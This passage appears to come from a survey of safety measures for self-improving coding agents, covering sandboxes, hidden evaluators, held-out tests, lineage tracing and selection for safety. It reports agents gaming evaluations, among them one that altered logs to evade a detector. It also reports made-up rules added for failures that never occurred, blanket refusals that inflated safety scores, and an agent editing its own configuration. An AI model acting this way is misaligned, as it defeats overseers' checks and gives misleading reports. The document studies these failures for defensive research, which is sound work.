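In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues say they keep the evaluator and the search loop fixed for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming, and to make runs comparable. They see making more of the system modifiable as future work.

Their side experiment with an editable rule for choosing parents shows the risk of such a step. The newest agent's rule chose parents for the whole archive, so a single bad edit, such as one that always chose the newest agent, could have affected every lineage. In practice, the agents wrote sensible rules.

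For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

### Sandboxes and time limits

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach while it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran in isolated environments with limited network access and couldn't modify the host machine. Hyperagents ran in containers with limits on time, memory and compute. These measures can contain a runaway process or a destructive command, and they work even if nobody understands the agent's code.

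Sandboxing and time limits don't stop an agent from gaming its evaluation, because it can do that inside the sandbox. A time limit also applies to only one run at a time, while an archive carries code and notes from one run to the next. Hyperagents used this carryover to build a memory that later generations consulted. The memory was useful, but it shows that a strict limit on each run doesn't limit what a lineage accumulates.

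Outside code can also enter a sandbox. According to the description of its shell tool, the starting hyperagent had no internet access but could install common packages from a mirror. Agents are poor at spotting malicious code in outside software. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, planted malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Across 371 samples, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3 percent of the time. Explicitly telling it to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69 percent.

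Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. This is reassuring about the agents but weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because an agent that only tries to fix software has little reason to test the sandbox's limits.

### Evaluators the agent can't see or edit

Hiding the evaluator makes it harder for an agent to write code aimed at a particular check, but the agent can still get past the evaluator if it can change the evidence the evaluator uses. Agent 114 got past a detector it couldn't see by changing the logs the detector relied on. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that giving agents control over the code that runs them seriously threatens the validity of evaluation.

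Hyperagents can edit their own logging, so the search program should keep its own record of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues log all prompts, tool calls, outputs and code changes, and have released these logs for others to audit.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step, o1 reads the private tests before it proposes a change, so its proposal could reveal part of an answer. The prompt asks for an improvement that isn't specific to one issue or project, but nothing else prevents such a leak.

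Zhang and colleagues reply that their manual inspection found no memorised answers, and He's analysis of the logs independently supports this. If o1 had regularly passed on answers, children should have solved the diagnosed tasks more often than the other tasks their parents had failed. They didn't, so leaks of this kind were probably rare.

Neither check rules out subtler leaks. o1 could learn from the private tests how a benchmark usually tests solutions, and propose changes that suit that kind of testing. Such a change would look general to a reviewer and might help equally with all the tasks. Withholding the private tests from o1 would prevent this, but might make its diagnoses worse.

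### Held-out tests

Held-out tests can show whether an agent has become better at new tasks or only at the ones used in the search. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends separate tasks for creating changes, choosing among them and reporting the final result. Its preferred split is by project, date or type of fault, because tasks from one project can share files and tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same pool of tasks for all three purposes in its main SWE-bench result.

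Zhang and colleagues did test each of their best agents on the other benchmark:

| Agent | Score on the other benchmark | Starting agent's score there |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent from the SWE-bench search | 28.9% on Polyglot | 14.2% |
| Best agent from the Polyglot search | 24.5% on SWE-bench | 20.0% |

The first result is strong evidence against memorisation, because the agent from the SWE-bench search did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved on it, which scored 30.7 percent. The second result is much weaker evidence. If the test used the usual 200 tasks, the gain is nine tasks, or about one standard error of the difference.

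A held-out test can miss an exploit that also works on the held-out tasks. Average scores also hide losses, so *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends counting newly solved and newly failed tasks separately. The Darwin Gödel Machine's typical SWE-bench edit, for example, broke nearly as many tasks as it fixed. No coding test shows whether an agent has become more willing to write malware.

### Tracing and removing a fault

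Once someone has noticed a fault, lineage records make it fairly easy to find the change responsible. If a lineage has 16 changes and the fault persists once introduced, a reviewer can find the change in four tests by testing the agent in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. A fault that shows up in only some runs takes more tests, because the reviewer has to run each agent several times.

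Deleting the first faulty agent and all its descendants removes every copy of the fault that spread by inheritance, but it can also discard useful improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, agent 24 introduced an important improvement, and many later agents built on it. If such an agent had a fault, this method would delete much of the archive's best work. The alternative is to repair each descendant separately, which takes longer and may break later changes that depend on the faulty code.

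Faults can also spread beyond an agent's descendants when agents share records or, like hyperagents, can read the whole archive. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes two cases from 2026 in which agents stored reusable skills. In work by Shang and colleagues, removing the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. In EVOMAL, by Wu and colleagues, agents copied malicious code from a planted skill into new skills, where it remained after the planted skill was gone.

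A full clean-up would therefore have to cover every agent whose designer had read the faulty one. If each designer reads the whole archive, that could mean every agent created after the faulty one.

The reasons recorded for a change can also be wrong. The same survey reports that in *Phantom Guardrails*, agents in 15 of 60 runs added lasting rules to their scaffolds in response to failures that had never happened. A reviewer who read only the stated reason would probably approve such a rule.

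Lineage records also don't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the search. Hyperagents run on closed models that their providers may update, and the models' output varies from run to run. A reviewer can see what happened from the logs but can't always rerun a step to find out why.

### How much people can review

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run produced 41 working agents in two weeks, or about three a day, so one person could read every code change as the run progressed. Reading the logs of everything the agents did would be much harder. If each agent attempted 60 tasks, there would be nearly 2,500 logs, which would take about 200 hours to read at five minutes each.

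The main hyperagents experiment was larger, with up to 2,500 attempted modifications across all its versions and runs.

Reviewing only the agent that people intend to use is more manageable. If a search picked parents uniformly at random, the thousandth agent would typically be only seven or eight edits from the start. Rules that favour high scorers can produce longer lineages, but these will still contain far fewer changes than the whole archive. But nobody would read the other branches, whose agents may have misbehaved during the search or passed on bad ideas.

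Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could also make the logic of an agent's code increasingly complex and hard for people to interpret. Robeyns and colleagues consider human observation a key safeguard for agents that change only their scaffolds, but clearly inadequate on its own for systems that also update their model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues say in the hyperagents paper that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may become strained or infeasible. They don't expect absolute guarantees or full interpretability to solve this. They see the central problem as deciding how much to trust such systems, given the possible benefits and risks, and think the answer depends partly on how transparent and controllable the systems are.

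They also argue that safety will increasingly depend on the quality of the evaluation that guides the search. They recommend varied tests that people refresh regularly, along with held-out tests and human oversight. Better tests reduce how much people have to read, but someone still has to decide what to test.

### Selecting for safety

A search can also select for safety. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) extends Meta Agent Search to do this. It starts from the same seven hand-designed scaffolds and creates ten new ones in each of 20 generations. It groups scaffolds with similar code and scores each one for capability and safety. A scaffold can become a parent if no other in its group is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

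The safety score is the share of adversarial prompts to which the scaffold responds safely, as judged by a language model. Rosser and Foerster also measured helpfulness, using questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA, but the search didn't select for it. They ran a separate search for each capability benchmark, with these held-out results:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
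|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP | Safest | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| MMLU | Safest | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA | Safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA | Best combination | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The safest of the seven starting scaffolds scored 40.8 on safety, so selection had a large effect. On MMLU, the safest scaffold was about as capable as the best one, but on DROP it was 17 points worse. Some of the difference between benchmarks may be due to chance, because each had only one search.

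Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4 percent with capability maintained or improved. The safety figure compares the chosen scaffold from each search with the safest starting scaffold. The capability claim holds for MMLU and GPQA but not for DROP, where the chosen scaffold is the safest in the table but has a capability of 62.0, compared with 78.0 for the best starting scaffold.

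Some scaffolds in the GPQA search also gamed the safety score by refusing any question outside their field, which is safe but unhelpful. The scaffold that scored 95.2 on safety scored only 49.6 on helpfulness, compared with 86.8 for a starting scaffold that reasons step by step. Rosser and Foerster excluded such scaffolds when they chose the best ones. The GPQA scaffold they chose scored 49.2 on safety, a modest gain over 40.8.

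The most capable scaffold in a group can become a parent however unsafe it is, because no other scaffold beats it on both capability and safety. Robeyns and colleagues suggest testing each agent for safety before it makes the next change. This could stop unsafe agents from becoming parents, but it would also remove any that might have led to better and safer ones.

Rosser and Foerster also ran the search in reverse, rewarding unsafe answers. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6 percent of the prompts, compared with 76.8 percent for the worst starting scaffold. They conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find, but the five-point gain is within the margin of error. The most capable scaffold from this search was unsafe only 26.0 percent of the time, and capability scores were a poor guide to safety in either direction.

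### Safety losses from ordinary improvement

A search can make agents less safe even when nobody rewards unsafe behaviour. Shao and colleagues call this "misevolution". In one experiment, they used AFlow, the tree search described earlier, to improve a workflow for ordinary programming tasks over 20 iterations. They tested the workflow on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

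The improved workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and had the model combine them or pick the best, a step that tended to favour detailed answers over cautious ones. If one attempt refuses 36.3 percent of the time and the workflow refuses only when three independent attempts all do, it refuses 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, of the time. This is close to the workflow's actual refusal rate, but partly by luck, because real attempts at the same request aren't independent.

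The Darwin Gödel Machine's search also found a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best one. A reviewer would have little reason to object to such a change, so detecting this kind of loss requires testing with harmful requests.

Stored experience can also make an agent less safe, even when the model's weights don't change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. When these strategies were included in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. This matters for archive-based systems that show agents records of earlier successes, although those records differ in form and may have a smaller effect.

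Simple fixes helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9 percent. Adding a safety instruction to the answer-combining step of the AFlow workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 percent.

In AgentBreeder, by contrast, safety scores rose slightly when Rosser and Foerster selected for capability alone. Their scaffolds answered exam questions, while Shao and colleagues' agents wrote code, so the two searches may have found different kinds of changes. Selecting for capability therefore risks reducing safety but doesn't always do so.

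### Can open-ended search be made safe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. They adopt a definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which requires an open-ended system to produce results that are both novel and learnable. Results are novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet later ones that are harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the system's history helps an observer predict its future.

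Sheth and colleagues then define the estimated risk of a future result A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h(A) is the harm it causes and M_t is what the observer knows at time t. A safety check can find that one result is below an acceptable level of risk while a later one is above it. Safety therefore needs repeated checks, and an approval given early in a search may not apply to the agents it produces later.

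In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated customer-service agent was tested every ten rounds and behaved stably until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. Sheth and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory, in which an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

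A result can be hard to predict without being harmful, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment. The learnability condition also helps oversight, since people who keep studying a system should get better at predicting it. Current systems may not be very novel. The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly rediscovered familiar features of coding agents, and hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations. Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems aren't yet in wide use, but argue that adaptive agents already show weaker forms of the same risks.

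The developers' best argument is that archive-based search is unusually easy to inspect. In the systems covered here, the archive stores changes as readable code, the model stays frozen, and people can return to an earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues add that the search could target safety if its evaluator measured safety or transparency. Their attempt to reduce invented tool use is evidence both for and against this claim, since agent 96 partly solved the problem but agent 114 gamed the evaluation.

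They also say that the limits of current models help keep the research safe. This argument is weaker now, because they ran their experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Jeff Clune, a senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, co-wrote *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), which warns that designers only indirectly influence what an open-ended search produces. *OMNI* (2023), by Clune, Jenny Zhang and others, calls open-ended algorithms inherently unpredictable. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* says researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together.

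Researchers still disagree about whether to address the risks before developing these systems further. Sheth and colleagues want the risks addressed first, while Zhang and colleagues think contained experiments are acceptable now and useful for learning how to control such systems. Zhang's group didn't deploy the agents they found, and they discourage others from using them outside a sandbox or in security-sensitive work.
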